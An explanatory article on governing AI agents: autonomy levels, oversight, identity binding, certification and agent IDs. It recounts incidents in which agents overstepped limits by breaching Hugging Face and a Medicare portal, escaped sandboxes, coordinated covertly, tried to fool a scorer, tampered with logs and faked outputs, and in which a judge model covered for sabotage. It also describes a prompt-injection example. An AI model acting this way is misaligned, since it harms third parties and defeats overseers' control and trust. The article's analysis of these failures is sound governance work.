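# Governance and infrastructure for controlling AI agents

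## What it means for decisions to pass to machines

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools and memory so that it can plan and carry out actions, not only answer questions. Companies now use agents to write software, deal with customers, buy goods, change records and assign work to other agents. The governance of AI agents covers the rules, institutions and technical systems people use to decide what an agent may do, monitor it, stop it, and answer for the damage when it goes wrong. People do some of this work by training the model, and the rest through technical systems and shared protocols outside it that shape how agents affect the world around them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls these systems and protocols agent infrastructure.

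For decades, software such as trading bots and ad-buying platforms has spent money without a person approving each transaction. But its designers gave it a fixed objective and a fixed set of actions, so an observer could mostly list in advance what it might do and how it might fail. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, see this as the difference between earlier software and agents built on language models. Such an agent takes a loosely worded goal, works out the steps itself and revises them as it goes, so the person's intention is far removed, in time and in detail, from any particular action.

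### One agent and the parties around it

Suppose an office manager tells an agent to renew the firm's supply contracts before they run out and to spend no more than last year. The forty contracts cover paper, coffee, cleaning, printers and so on. The agent opens the contract folder, lists the end dates, writes to suppliers for quotes, compares the replies and fills in the renewal forms in the firm's purchasing system.

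The firm is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The office manager is the user, who makes the request. The developer is whoever built the model or the agent, and the deployer is whoever puts it to use, here also the firm. The suppliers are counterparties, meaning the people, services or other agents that an agent deals with. If a supplier uses an agent to answer its sales mailbox, that agent is also a counterparty.

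A law office across the street may run the same product. Chan and colleagues would count these as two agent instances, each a running copy with its own user, history, tools and permissions. The distinction matters when something goes wrong, because a complaint that "the agent overpaid for toner" is not much use until someone knows which copy did it, for whom, and with whose permissions.

One of the quotations contains a line telling any AI that reads the file to treat the offer as already approved. If the agent complies, it has fallen to prompt injection, in which text placed in material an agent reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. The supplier would then have directed the agent without having any authority over it.

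In law, an agent is someone whom a principal has authorised to act and who can bind that principal. Tang and Saadé warn readers not to apply that meaning to the technical term "agent".

### Capability, autonomy and authority

Capability is what the agent can do. The supply agent can read a contract, write a passable e-mail and submit an order. Autonomy is how far it may go before a person must decide, approve or be told. Formal authority is the right to decide. For example, the firm's rules might let the office manager sign contracts up to £10,000 and require larger ones to go to the finance director.

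Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can decide how autonomous an agent is separately from how capable it is, though people often assume that a more capable agent must be more autonomous. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent whose only tool is a calculator has a great deal if it runs all day in the background with nobody checking.

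Authority is likewise separate from autonomy. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines the two independently in its TGP scheme, so an agent may have permission to take part in a purchase and still have to wait for a person before the purchase goes through. At a higher level, an agent carries out consequential actions by itself, but only within limits on its authority. At the top level, it may also pass some of that authority to subordinate agents.

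The fourth thing, decision agency, is harder to see. It is the practical power to choose and carry out an action, whoever formally holds the authority, and it can pass to a machine while the formal authority stays with a person. In the first month, the office manager reads every quotation. By the third month, forty renewals arrive in one batch with a recommended supplier beside each, and she signs them all in ten minutes. The firm's rules have not changed, and hers is still the only signature that counts. But the agent made most of the choices earlier, when it picked which suppliers to ask and how to weigh price against delivery time. She can reject any recommendation on the list, but she has no chance to object when the agent leaves out an option without her knowing.

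A high approval rate does not prove that decisions have passed to an agent, because a manager with a good human assistant also signs most of what lands on her desk. A better test is whether she would catch a bad proposal, such as a plainly overpriced contract, among those the agent sends her. If she would not, the agent is making the decisions, even though she signs the approvals.

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) described agents taking on more and more of the coding. People still set priorities, judged which ideas to pursue and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy, so they kept formal authority. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reported on the company's November follow-up, which also covered where the central ideas behind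 its models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers on pretraining (the first, broad stage of training) credited people with all of these ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. Researchers on post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These accounts are people's recollections of their own work, so they are only a hint that choices are forming before they reach the person who approves them.

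### Scales of autonomy

Engineers were grading how far decisions pass to machines long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank, who in 1978 drew up a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea machines. In the scale's familiar form, the computer gives no help at level one. It offers all the options at level two, a few at level three and one at level four. At level five it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level six it allows a limited time for a veto before it acts. From level seven the computer acts without waiting for the person. It always informs the person afterwards at level seven, only on request at level eight, and only if it "decides" to at level nine. At level ten it ignores the person.

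Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the work into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each of which can have its own level of automation. The supply agent might score near the top on the first two, in the middle on the third, and low on the fourth, because the manager still signs. These separate scores explain the batch of forty better than any overall score could, because heavy automation of the early stages narrows the later choice even when a person formally makes it.

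Feng and colleagues instead ask what role is left to the user. Their scale has five levels, and the same supply agent, with the same model and tools, could work at any of them.

| Role of the user | What the supply agent does | What the office manager does |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Summarises a contract or drafts an e-mail on request | Plans the renewals, chooses the suppliers, places the orders |
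| Collaborator | Drafts a plan and works through its share of the contracts | Edits the plan, keeps some contracts for herself, can take over any task |
| Consultant | Leads the work, and asks whether delivery time matters more than price | Answers questions and requests changes, but does not take the controls |
| Approver | Chooses suppliers and prepares orders; stops only when stuck or when it reaches an action on an agreed list, such as any contract longer than a year | Approves or refuses those actions, supplies missing passwords |
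| Observer | Renews all forty contracts, working around any obstacle | Reads the activity log; can only switch the agent off |

The step from consultant to approver is bigger than it looks, because the agent no longer asks what the manager wants from a cleaning contract but picks one and asks the manager to approve it. Feng and colleagues warn that disengaged users may approve without reading, and that the agent may fail to recognise which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval. They think the risks of the observer level may outweigh the benefits in most cases. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and scales, classifies fully autonomous agents as not yet in operation.

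Evidence from use suggests that autonomy is only partly a design decision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) concludes that the model, the user and the product together produce the autonomy that an agent exercises. A developer can build the supply agent to consult the manager, but if she answers every question with "whatever you think best", the agent ends up making the decisions without anyone changing a setting. The level of autonomy can also differ from one action to the next. The firm may be happy for the agent to reorder paper without asking but unwilling to let it sign a three-year printer lease.

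Policy documents often use coarser terms. A person is in the loop when the action waits for her decision. She is on the loop when the agent acts without waiting for her, but she is watching and can step in. She is out of the loop when nobody is in a position to step in before the action takes effect. These terms describe a person's position at a given action, so they map only loosely onto the five roles. An approver is in the loop for contracts longer than a year and may be out of it for everything else. An observer is on the loop while she has the log open, but out of it if she reads Friday's log on Monday.

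### How far the shift has gone

No one has a way to measure decision agency directly. The available figures measure related things: how hard a task agents can complete, how long people let agents work on their own, how closely people supervise them, and how much internet traffic comes from machines.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of capability. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs models on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

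The horizon in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. They also don't always succeed on tasks as long as their horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity. A note by METR (2026) on the measure's limits put horizons 40 to 100 times lower for visual computer use, such as the clicking through screens that a purchasing system may require.

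The measure also now has an upper limit. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January holds 228 tasks, of which only 31 take a person eight hours or longer, so few tasks can distinguish between strong models. Understanding AI, a newsletter, noted that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the evaluations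 that models designed for them useful.

Results from real work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing one kind of production code. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such data as proof that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents do in practice. He is probably right about the level, at least for messy work that a program cannot grade, and METR itself reports that scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result. But the estimated success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks still doubled in seven months, which is fast, though Infobae reports that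 OpenAI concedes part of the gain may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate.

How much work people leave to agents is a separate question, which Anthropic's February study examines in the most detail. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median turn, measured from when the agent starts working to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. Turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The increase was smooth across model releases, whereas an increase caused only by better models should have come in jumps. Anthropic infers that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. That is plausible, but as Anthropic notes, a 45-minute turn cannot be compared with a METR horizon, because the first is machine running time and the second is the time tasks take humans.

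The same study sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from Anthropic's customers. A person appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73% of them, and 0.8% looked irreversible. Human involvement was 87% on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Claude classified the calls, and manual checks found that it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement as an upper bound. But the figures can also miss human review, since a customer may check the work later, out of Anthropic's sight. Nearly half of the calls were software engineering, where mistakes are comparatively easy to test for and catch, and all came from one provider in one winter. They are therefore limited evidence about offices renewing contracts.

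It also predates a large increase in the volume of agent work, at least at the frontier. According to Infobae, by October the average OpenAI researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent labour per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, and at peak times two-thirds of researchers had four or more agents running at once. A person running four agents is not following each one's work as it happens.

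Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for over 20% of the web, reported in July that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, present this as agent traffic crossing a historic threshold. This is the most quoted figure, but it is the least useful for judging how many decisions have passed to machines. It appears to count only requests for web pages, many of them from older kinds of bots. The Stack, a technology news site, gives Cloudflare's August figure as 60.5% of page requests, which doesn't measure time spent, and people still account for most of the time spent online (The Washington Times, 2026). Bots with no connection to AI already made half of all page requests in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Cloudflare report reveals global internet internet traffic grew 19% in 2025*. Much of the newer traffic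 is crawlers collecting text to train models. Even within AI-driven traffic, agents carrying out tasks in a browser made up only about 1.7% in 2025, according to data from the security firm Human Security reported in *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*.

That small share may be growing very quickly. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) cite a Cloudflare figure that requests from AI agents rose by more than 1,700%, but they do not give the starting level needed to calculate a share.

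## Why controls outside the model are needed

When the office manager renewed the supply contracts herself, several incidental limits reduced the harm she could do. She was one person getting through perhaps five contracts a day, she would have to answer for a bad deal, and a colleague might question an order for three years' worth of toner. When an agent makes the choices, these limits disappear unless someone replaces them, and training the agent to choose well replaces only some of them.

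### The limits that come with human decisions

A manager who misuses her authority may lose a promotion, her licence or her liberty, and knowing this affects what she does beforehand. An agent has no comparable fear of consequences. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, calls this gap accountability asymmetry. After an agent does damage, engineers can retrain it, take away its tools or shut it down, which may prevent a repeat. But the agent had no career to protect when it acted, and the consequences fall on the people and organisations around it.

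DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could get the job to finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or removing the diagnostic that shows the physics going wrong. A scientist who did this knowingly would risk her reputation. An agent may predict as well as she could that the change will hide the fault, but make it anyway because its deployment rewards finished runs. Better prediction could even make things worse by helping the agent find shortcuts that cause problems later.

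Giving agents something to fear may not make them easier to control. DeBardeleben notes that most deployed systems have no lasting preferences about their own future, and a strong preference for survival would give an agent a reason to resist shutdown or conceal its defects.

This argument holds even if people are often bad at their jobs. DeBardeleben accepts that accountability is often weak and unfair, and that many AI systems will outperform many people. An agent that usually chose better suppliers than a human manager could still be harder to govern, because it works fast and there are many copies of it.

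An AI agent can act faster than people can notice its mistakes. If a manager starts signing bad contracts, the finance director may see the first invoice before the manager has signed the tenth contract, but an agent can send forty orders before anyone has read one. A firm therefore needs to check an agent's orders before they go out or have a way to reverse them.

Another problem is that copies of one agent may all make the same mistake. A misleading quotation will fool some of forty office managers, who each have slightly different blind spots, but it may fool all forty copies of an agent. Hadfield and colleagues add that people can clone agents, split them into separate versions or merge them, so it may be unclear which agent made the mistake.

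Copying a model also weakens the check that colleagues provide, since a second copy reviewing the first is likely to miss the same things. Even a model in a different role may not be an independent check. DeBardeleben cites simulated experiments by Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run it objected to, and an AI judge that read the record declined to report the sabotage because it shared the objection.

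Open-ended tasks make it harder to know what to check for. An ordinary program returns an error when it cannot open a page, but an agent looks for another way to get the information. This is useful when a supplier's price list has moved to a new address, but dangerous when someone has deliberately restricted access to the page.

An agent can also harm people who had no say in its use. The firm that chose the supply agent can decide how closely to watch it, but a stranger whose website the agent damages has no such control and may not know whose agent it was. Hadfield and colleagues point out that people harmed by untraceable agents have no recourse. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents turned a German wiki into a message board where they swapped tips on cheating in the company's tests.

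### Changing the agent and changing its surroundings

Developers can change the agent itself by training it further, filtering the data it learns from or rewriting its instructions. Chan and colleagues call these system-level interventions. Developers, and other people and organisations, can instead build agent infrastructure around it. Chan and colleagues compare the choice to road safety. Driver training changes the driver, while traffic lights, roundabouts, emergency lanes and speed cameras change the road and affect everyone who uses it, including people who learned to drive badly or somewhere else.

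Some traffic controls are closer analogies for agent controls than others. A speed camera works because drivers dislike fines. An agent doesn't, so the fine has to reach the person or firm behind it, which requires something like a number plate to identify them. A roundabout slows a car whatever the driver intends, so it is a closer match for a control that acts on the agent directly.

Chan and colleagues identify three functions of agent infrastructure. They exclude from the term the systems an agent needs to run, such as its memory or the computers it runs on.

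| Function | Main tools | What it could do for the supply agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution: linking actions and other information to a particular agent, its user or someone else | Identity binding, which links an agent to a legal person who can be held to account; certificates about what the agent is and may do; agent IDs that carry this information | A supplier checks that an order really comes from an agent acting for the firm |
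| Interaction: shaping how agents deal with counterparties | Separate channels for agent traffic; oversight layers that let someone step in; shared languages for agents; ways to enforce agreements between them | The purchasing system holds any contract longer than a year until the manager approves it |
| Response: detecting and remedying harm | Incident reports; rollbacks, which void or reverse an action | A supplier reports a duplicate order and the firm cancels it |

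These tools differ in how many people have to adopt them before they are useful. A firm can install an oversight layer or a rollback system by itself and benefit immediately, but an agent ID is useless until suppliers recognise it.

Infrastructure can also encourage better training. Browsers warn people about websites that lack HTTPS, the protocol that secures web connections. Chan and colleagues suggest that a certification system could similarly warn counterparties about agents that lack certain safeguards. A developer whose agents kept triggering the warning would have a commercial reason to improve them.

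They describe their catalogue as incomplete. It omits the sandbox, an isolated computer where an agent can run code without affecting anything outside. Sandboxes are also controls outside the model, and they were central to what went wrong in 2026.

### Why better training does not settle the matter

Even rapid improvements in training may not remove the need for controls outside the model. Agents that reliably did what their principals wanted and respected other people's access restrictions would need much less containment, which is a good reason to work on training. But nobody has shown that training can reduce the rate of harmful actions to zero, and at high volume even a low rate adds up. An agent that oversteps once in 100,000 actions will do so about ten times in a million.

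Training can also reinforce unwanted behaviour. OpenAI examined a training run that contributed to the model behind its most serious incident and found that the model cheated in increasingly complex ways as the run went on, such as by searching for hidden files and probing the limits of its tools. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that training rewarded some of this behaviour and so reinforced it.

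A developer who solved these problems would solve them only for its own agents. A supplier cannot retrain the firm's agent and may be unable to inspect it. Criminals can instruct agents to run scams. Chan and colleagues also note that models are hard to make robust against people trying to mislead them, and that companies may want certification, insurance or proof of identity before they trust an agent with valuable work.

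Some problems remain even when every agent behaves well. Two excellent drivers who reach a crossroads at the same time still need to know who goes first. A perfectly trained supply agent still has to show the supplier that the firm authorised the order.

DeBardeleben supports this view with Anthropic's June release of two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic reported little misaligned behaviour (conduct that departs from what people intended), but it still restricted access to the less guarded Mythos because of the damage its hacking skills could do. The US government later imposed its own restrictions. He argues that neither Anthropic nor the government treated good alignment results as sufficient. Their decisions are evidence of what they believed, but they may have been too cautious.

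### The Hugging Face breach

The best-documented test of the argument came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation in which agents must exploit software flaws to obtain a hidden answer. When it first disclosed its part in the breach, OpenAI (2026) said it had wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks and left off the classifiers that block such activity in its products. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, and OpenAI had not given them a way to communicate with one another.

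The agents found ways to message each other and to access the internet, which was forbidden. An agent first messaged others on 12 May, during training. An internal team at OpenAI saw the messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. The leaders closed the holes they had found, rebuilt the affected service and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board, and on 11 July they got into Hugging Face's servers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's technical report as an account of several warnings that the company missed or did not act on.

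METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on six days that two METR staff and Greenblatt, a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent at OpenAI. Greenblatt's summary of the same title (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Hugging Face later reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions over several days, according to DeBardeleben.

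Within four hours, agents had a general way to cheat on the test. They then reasoned that the automatic scorer might reject answers obtained by cheating. Agents most often joined the break-in to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI says its version of the scorer never made this check, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

Several outside controls were missing or too weak. OpenAI already used software to monitor its models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring. METR and Redwood did not check the estimate because their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how well safeguards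 worked.

OpenAI had separated the agents from one another in sandboxes, but all of them could reach the same internal service for installing software, and faults in that service undid the separation.

The agents also had no reliable way to tell who was entitled to give orders. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead. Better training might have made the first agent more suspicious, but a system that accepted instructions only from verified principals would have rejected the message however trusting the agent was.

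Attribution was also slow. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI began investigating after an alert on 19 July, connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and said publicly on 21 July that its models were responsible. In this case the operator was a large company that investigated and admitted responsibility, but Hadfield and colleagues warn that a malicious operator could hide the evidence.

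One control did hold when agents tried to rewrite the records of what they had done. They altered some logs within their reach, but the transcripts that investigators used came from a different source, and Greenblatt reports no successful edit of that source in the period the team examined. More than 7% of the transcripts did contain faked tool outputs, but the ones the team saw were tests that were easy to notice. An agent's own account of its work is evidently poor evidence, and a record is much better evidence if the agent cannot write to it.

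The breach is weaker evidence about training. OpenAI had asked the models to hack and had reduced their refusals, so the breach doesn't show how a fully safeguarded model would behave. OpenAI still judged it a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and took no part. This supports training because it shows that some restraint survived, but hundreds of other agents joined in, which is a reason not to rely on training.

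In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when the model used ChatGPT's normal system prompt (its standing instructions) and harness (the software that connects the model to its tools). Rewriting a prompt is a change to the agent in Chan and colleagues' scheme, so the result suggests that such changes can have a large effect, although OpenAI's summary does not separate the effect of the prompt from that of the harness.

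The independent investigation was also narrow. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July (Fortune, 2026). The first messages came two months earlier, and the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued until 19 July. For events outside the investigated dates, the public depends mainly on OpenAI's account.

### The Medicare portal and Anthropic's tests

In the Australian case, OpenAI had asked a model in training to find how much communities in Victoria spent per person on medicines for skin conditions. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* (2026) reports that the model was supposed to use public statistics. After it failed to get non-public data from another government body, it broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, though nobody had asked it to hack anything. It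 read internal program files and settings, and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, and a government review found that it had accessed no sensitive personal data.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out a fairly exact timeline, based on documents that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent entered the portal at around 4 or 5 a.m. Australian eastern time on 19 June. The Prime Minister gave the date as 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026), perhaps because it was still the 18th in the United States. Press accounts disagree about when OpenAI found out, but its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. On 10 September the team emailed Services Australia, the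 agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the email almost 36 hours later, and the Prime Minister's office heard of the incident nine days after the email was sent.

The agent's break-in took part of one morning. OpenAI's first known record of it dates from 54 days later, and OpenAI told the agency 29 days after that.

No control outside the model stopped the agent when it went from reading public pages to exploiting a flaw, and nobody at OpenAI intervened at the time. The portal's own defences also failed. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the breach was not very sophisticated and agreed that it might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. There was also no dependable way to tell the victim,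 as OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that reporting such breaches was at their discretion, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

Searching for incidents after they happen is expensive. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of data for signs of similar behaviour. By then, the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents.

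The case shows that an agent can break into a system without being told to hack. But the model was a prototype without the usual safeguards of a public product, so the case is weak evidence of how often customers' agents do this. A human attacker could have used the same flaw, and a better-secured portal would have kept both out.

In Anthropic's incidents, models under test reached other organisations' systems after a configuration error gave them internet access, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. Checking the network settings before each test, or adding a second barrier, might have kept the models offline. But the error does not explain why the models went on to reach other organisations' systems, so the incidents are also a reason to improve the models.

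Biometric Update concludes from these cases that an agent's risk depends on its credentials, tools and network access as well as on the model. That seems right, though all of the incidents arose before the systems reached customers. The safeguards in finished products might have prevented most of them, and OpenAI's 100-fold reduction offers some support for this. But many of the safeguards absent from the OpenAI tests, such as classifiers and monitors, are themselves outside the model. If agents behave acceptably only while those are running, they still need controls outside the model.

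The cases do not show how common such behaviour is. About a hundred affected organisations is few compared with billions of runs, which suggests that serious incidents are rare per run, although the search was unfinished and some incidents may have left little trace. Even at a low rate, some incidents are to be expected over so many runs.

### Whether this is ordinary operations safety

Most of this may be familiar to people who run computer systems. Narrow permissions, separate test environments, a second approval for risky changes, logs that nobody can alter and ways to undo mistakes all predate AI agents. DeBardeleben raises this objection to his own paper, which he says might seem only to rename the operations safety that supercomputing centres already practise.

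DeBardeleben concedes most of this. The controls he recommends are ordinary, and he thinks people discussing AI governance go wrong when they turn to moral language before considering them. His answer is that when a system chooses and carries out its own actions, permissions, approvals and logs put the deployer's responsibility into effect before the damage is done. The deployer may be liable for any harm and so has good reason to be careful, but a lawsuit comes afterwards, and something has to stop the agent from submitting the bad run in the meantime.

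This is a good reason to take ordinary controls seriously, but it does not show that anyone needs to build new ones. The incidents make a stronger case for building them. OpenAI's security team largely followed good practice when it responded to the outage in early July. It blocked a known route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. Those steps can be enough for a software fault, which does not look for another way in, but the agents had a new message board by 8 July. Security engineers have always planned for intruders and dishonest staff, but an organisation may now have to apply the same precautions to its own test runs.

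Operations safety also usually covers only an organisation's own systems. A supercomputing centre can restrict its own agents, but it cannot make a stranger's agent identify itself or ensure that a warning reaches the right people in another country. Services Australia had no practical way to learn whose agent had been in its portal until OpenAI wrote to a public inbox. Chan and colleagues' proposals add to existing practice here, rather than just renaming it, because organisations that don't know each other need shared arrangements to trace agents and respond to incidents.

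How much control an agent needs depends on what it can change. DeBardeleben would require few controls for an assistant that only reads and summarises logs, and many more for one that can alter records or submit jobs. He suggests that a less capable model whose changes are queued for review may be safer than a more capable one with direct access and little logging. This is his engineering judgement, and he offers no experiment comparing the two.

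## Identifying agents and the people who answer for them

To limit an agent's powers or make its owner pay for damage, people have to know which agent acted and for whom. Services Australia learned this only from OpenAI's email, and the same problem can also arise inside a single office.

### Why a login is not enough

Suppose the office manager lets the supply agent use her username and password for the firm's purchasing system. She orders a box of pens, and four minutes later the agent orders three years' worth of toner. The system records both orders under her account. The finance director can't tell from the record who ordered the toner, because the system never received that information.

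Most online services identify people by their accounts, as Tang and Saadé point out. The services' logs tie actions to credentials, network addresses and session details, so an administrator may be unable to tell whether a person, an agent or both together took an action. The agent may keep its own log, but a supplier can't see it and has little reason to trust it.

Many firms work this way. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey by the software company Gravitee in which only 21.9% of organisations gave agents their own identities. Another 45.6% ran them on shared API keys, which are passwords for software, and the rest let them borrow human credentials. A shared key is even less informative than the manager's password, since it doesn't narrow the search to one person.

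An IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, is not enough to identify an agent or the person who answers for it. Everyone in an office may share one address, and it may change from one day to the next.

Tokens are better, but each works for only one service. When someone clicks a "log in with Google" button, a system called OAuth gives the software a token, a limited pass to that person's account. A paper supplier could issue one to the supply agent and record its use separately from the manager's own visits. But the coffee supplier would issue a different token, and Chan and colleagues note that neither token would show that the same agent had visited both suppliers. A token also wouldn't link a sub-agent to the agent that created it, or help when two agents deal with each other directly.

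Engineers have partly solved the borrowed-login problem. Under a scheme from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, the agent exchanges the user's token for a new one that names the user and the agent in separate fields. The purchasing system could then record that the supply agent ordered the toner on the manager's behalf. According to Otsuka and colleagues, this works well when a person delegates directly to one agent, but not when that agent delegates to others.

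### Identity binding

Chan and colleagues divide identity binding into two steps. The first is to check that a person or firm is who they claim to be, and the second is to link that identity to an agent or one of its actions.

A trusted intermediary could hold the name of the firm responsible for an agent and reveal it only when someone has good reason to ask, much as internet providers hand over customer details in criminal investigations. The alternative is to attach the name to whatever the agent produces, but people can remove such labels, and the firm may not want every supplier to read them.

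An agent may also need to be linked to several parties. The office manager used the supply agent, the finance director may have reviewed its work, and an insurer may have agreed to cover its mistakes. Binding an agent to a party is useful even when that party is not fully to blame, because it gives anyone the agent harms someone to approach first.

Binding can also make strangers more willing to deal with an agent. Chan and colleagues compare this to ride-hailing, where passengers are more willing to get into a stranger's car because the company has checked the driver's identity. Binding also makes it harder for one person to pose as many people. They cite a US case in which someone took millions of dollars from Spotify by generating music and creating fake accounts to stream it.

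It is less clear how small an action is worth binding to a legal person. Binding every mouse click is probably impractical, so Chan and colleagues ask whether binding groups of actions would be better. For the supply agent, a completed order would be a sensible unit.

### Certification

A certificate contains a specific claim about an agent, such as which tools it can use, how much it may do without human approval, or whether it deletes confidential information after a negotiation. Such claims are useful to a supplier, who can't tell whether an agent is safe to deal with just from knowing that a respectable firm answers for it.

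The user, the deployer or an outside auditor could make claims about an agent. The user knows what she told the agent to do but has an interest in making it look trustworthy. An auditor is more independent but may need to read the agent's logs, which can contain private information. In Google's A2A protocol, a shared standard for communication between agents, the operator describes its own agent in an "agent card" that lists the agent's skills and how to connect to it. A digital signature can show that nobody has altered the card since the operator signed it, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that no third party vouches for the card's contents, so a dishonest operator can publish false claims.

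A supplier has to verify both that the claim is true and that the certificate belongs to the agent it is dealing with. For the second check, special hardware can prove to an outsider that a computer is running specific, unmodified code. This does not establish that the code will behave well, because an agent that has read a malicious quotation may misbehave while still running the approved code.

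Some claims about agents cannot be verified. Chan and colleagues say a certificate should cover only what current science can establish. They note that it may be impossible, for example, to set a useful limit on the chance that an agent will ever break a safety rule. Sometimes a counterparty can check the agent's work instead of relying on a certificate. For example, a customer who buys code from an agent can test the code.

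Nobody has settled when a certificate should lapse. A claim about how an agent will behave becomes less reliable the longer the agent runs, because the agent keeps adding to its memory. A certifier would presumably also withdraw a certificate when the operator changes the model or gives the agent new tools, and suppliers would need to hear about the withdrawal promptly. Otsuka and colleagues describe a system called CAEP, in which the issuer notifies services as soon as it withdraws a credential, so that they don't keep accepting it until it expires.

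### Agent IDs

An agent ID is, at a minimum, a unique identifier for one agent instance, like the tail number on an aircraft. It may also include the agent's certificates and its link to a legal person. The identifier needs cryptographic protection, or anyone could copy it.

IDs are most useful when several organisations have each seen part of what an agent did. If the supply agent sends duplicate orders to six suppliers, each may assume the duplicate is an isolated clerical error. A shared identifier would let the suppliers see the pattern and block that agent without blocking every customer that uses the same product.

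But this kind of tracing conflicts with privacy, because an identifier that lets six suppliers recognise a faulty agent also lets them compile a record of everything the firm buys.

### The August 2026 design

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues describe an ID system meant to keep agents traceable without naming their owners in every transaction. Participants designed it at a workshop that Hadfield and the Center for AI Safety held on 8 and 9 August 2026 for 25 people from AI companies, universities, regulators and standards bodies.

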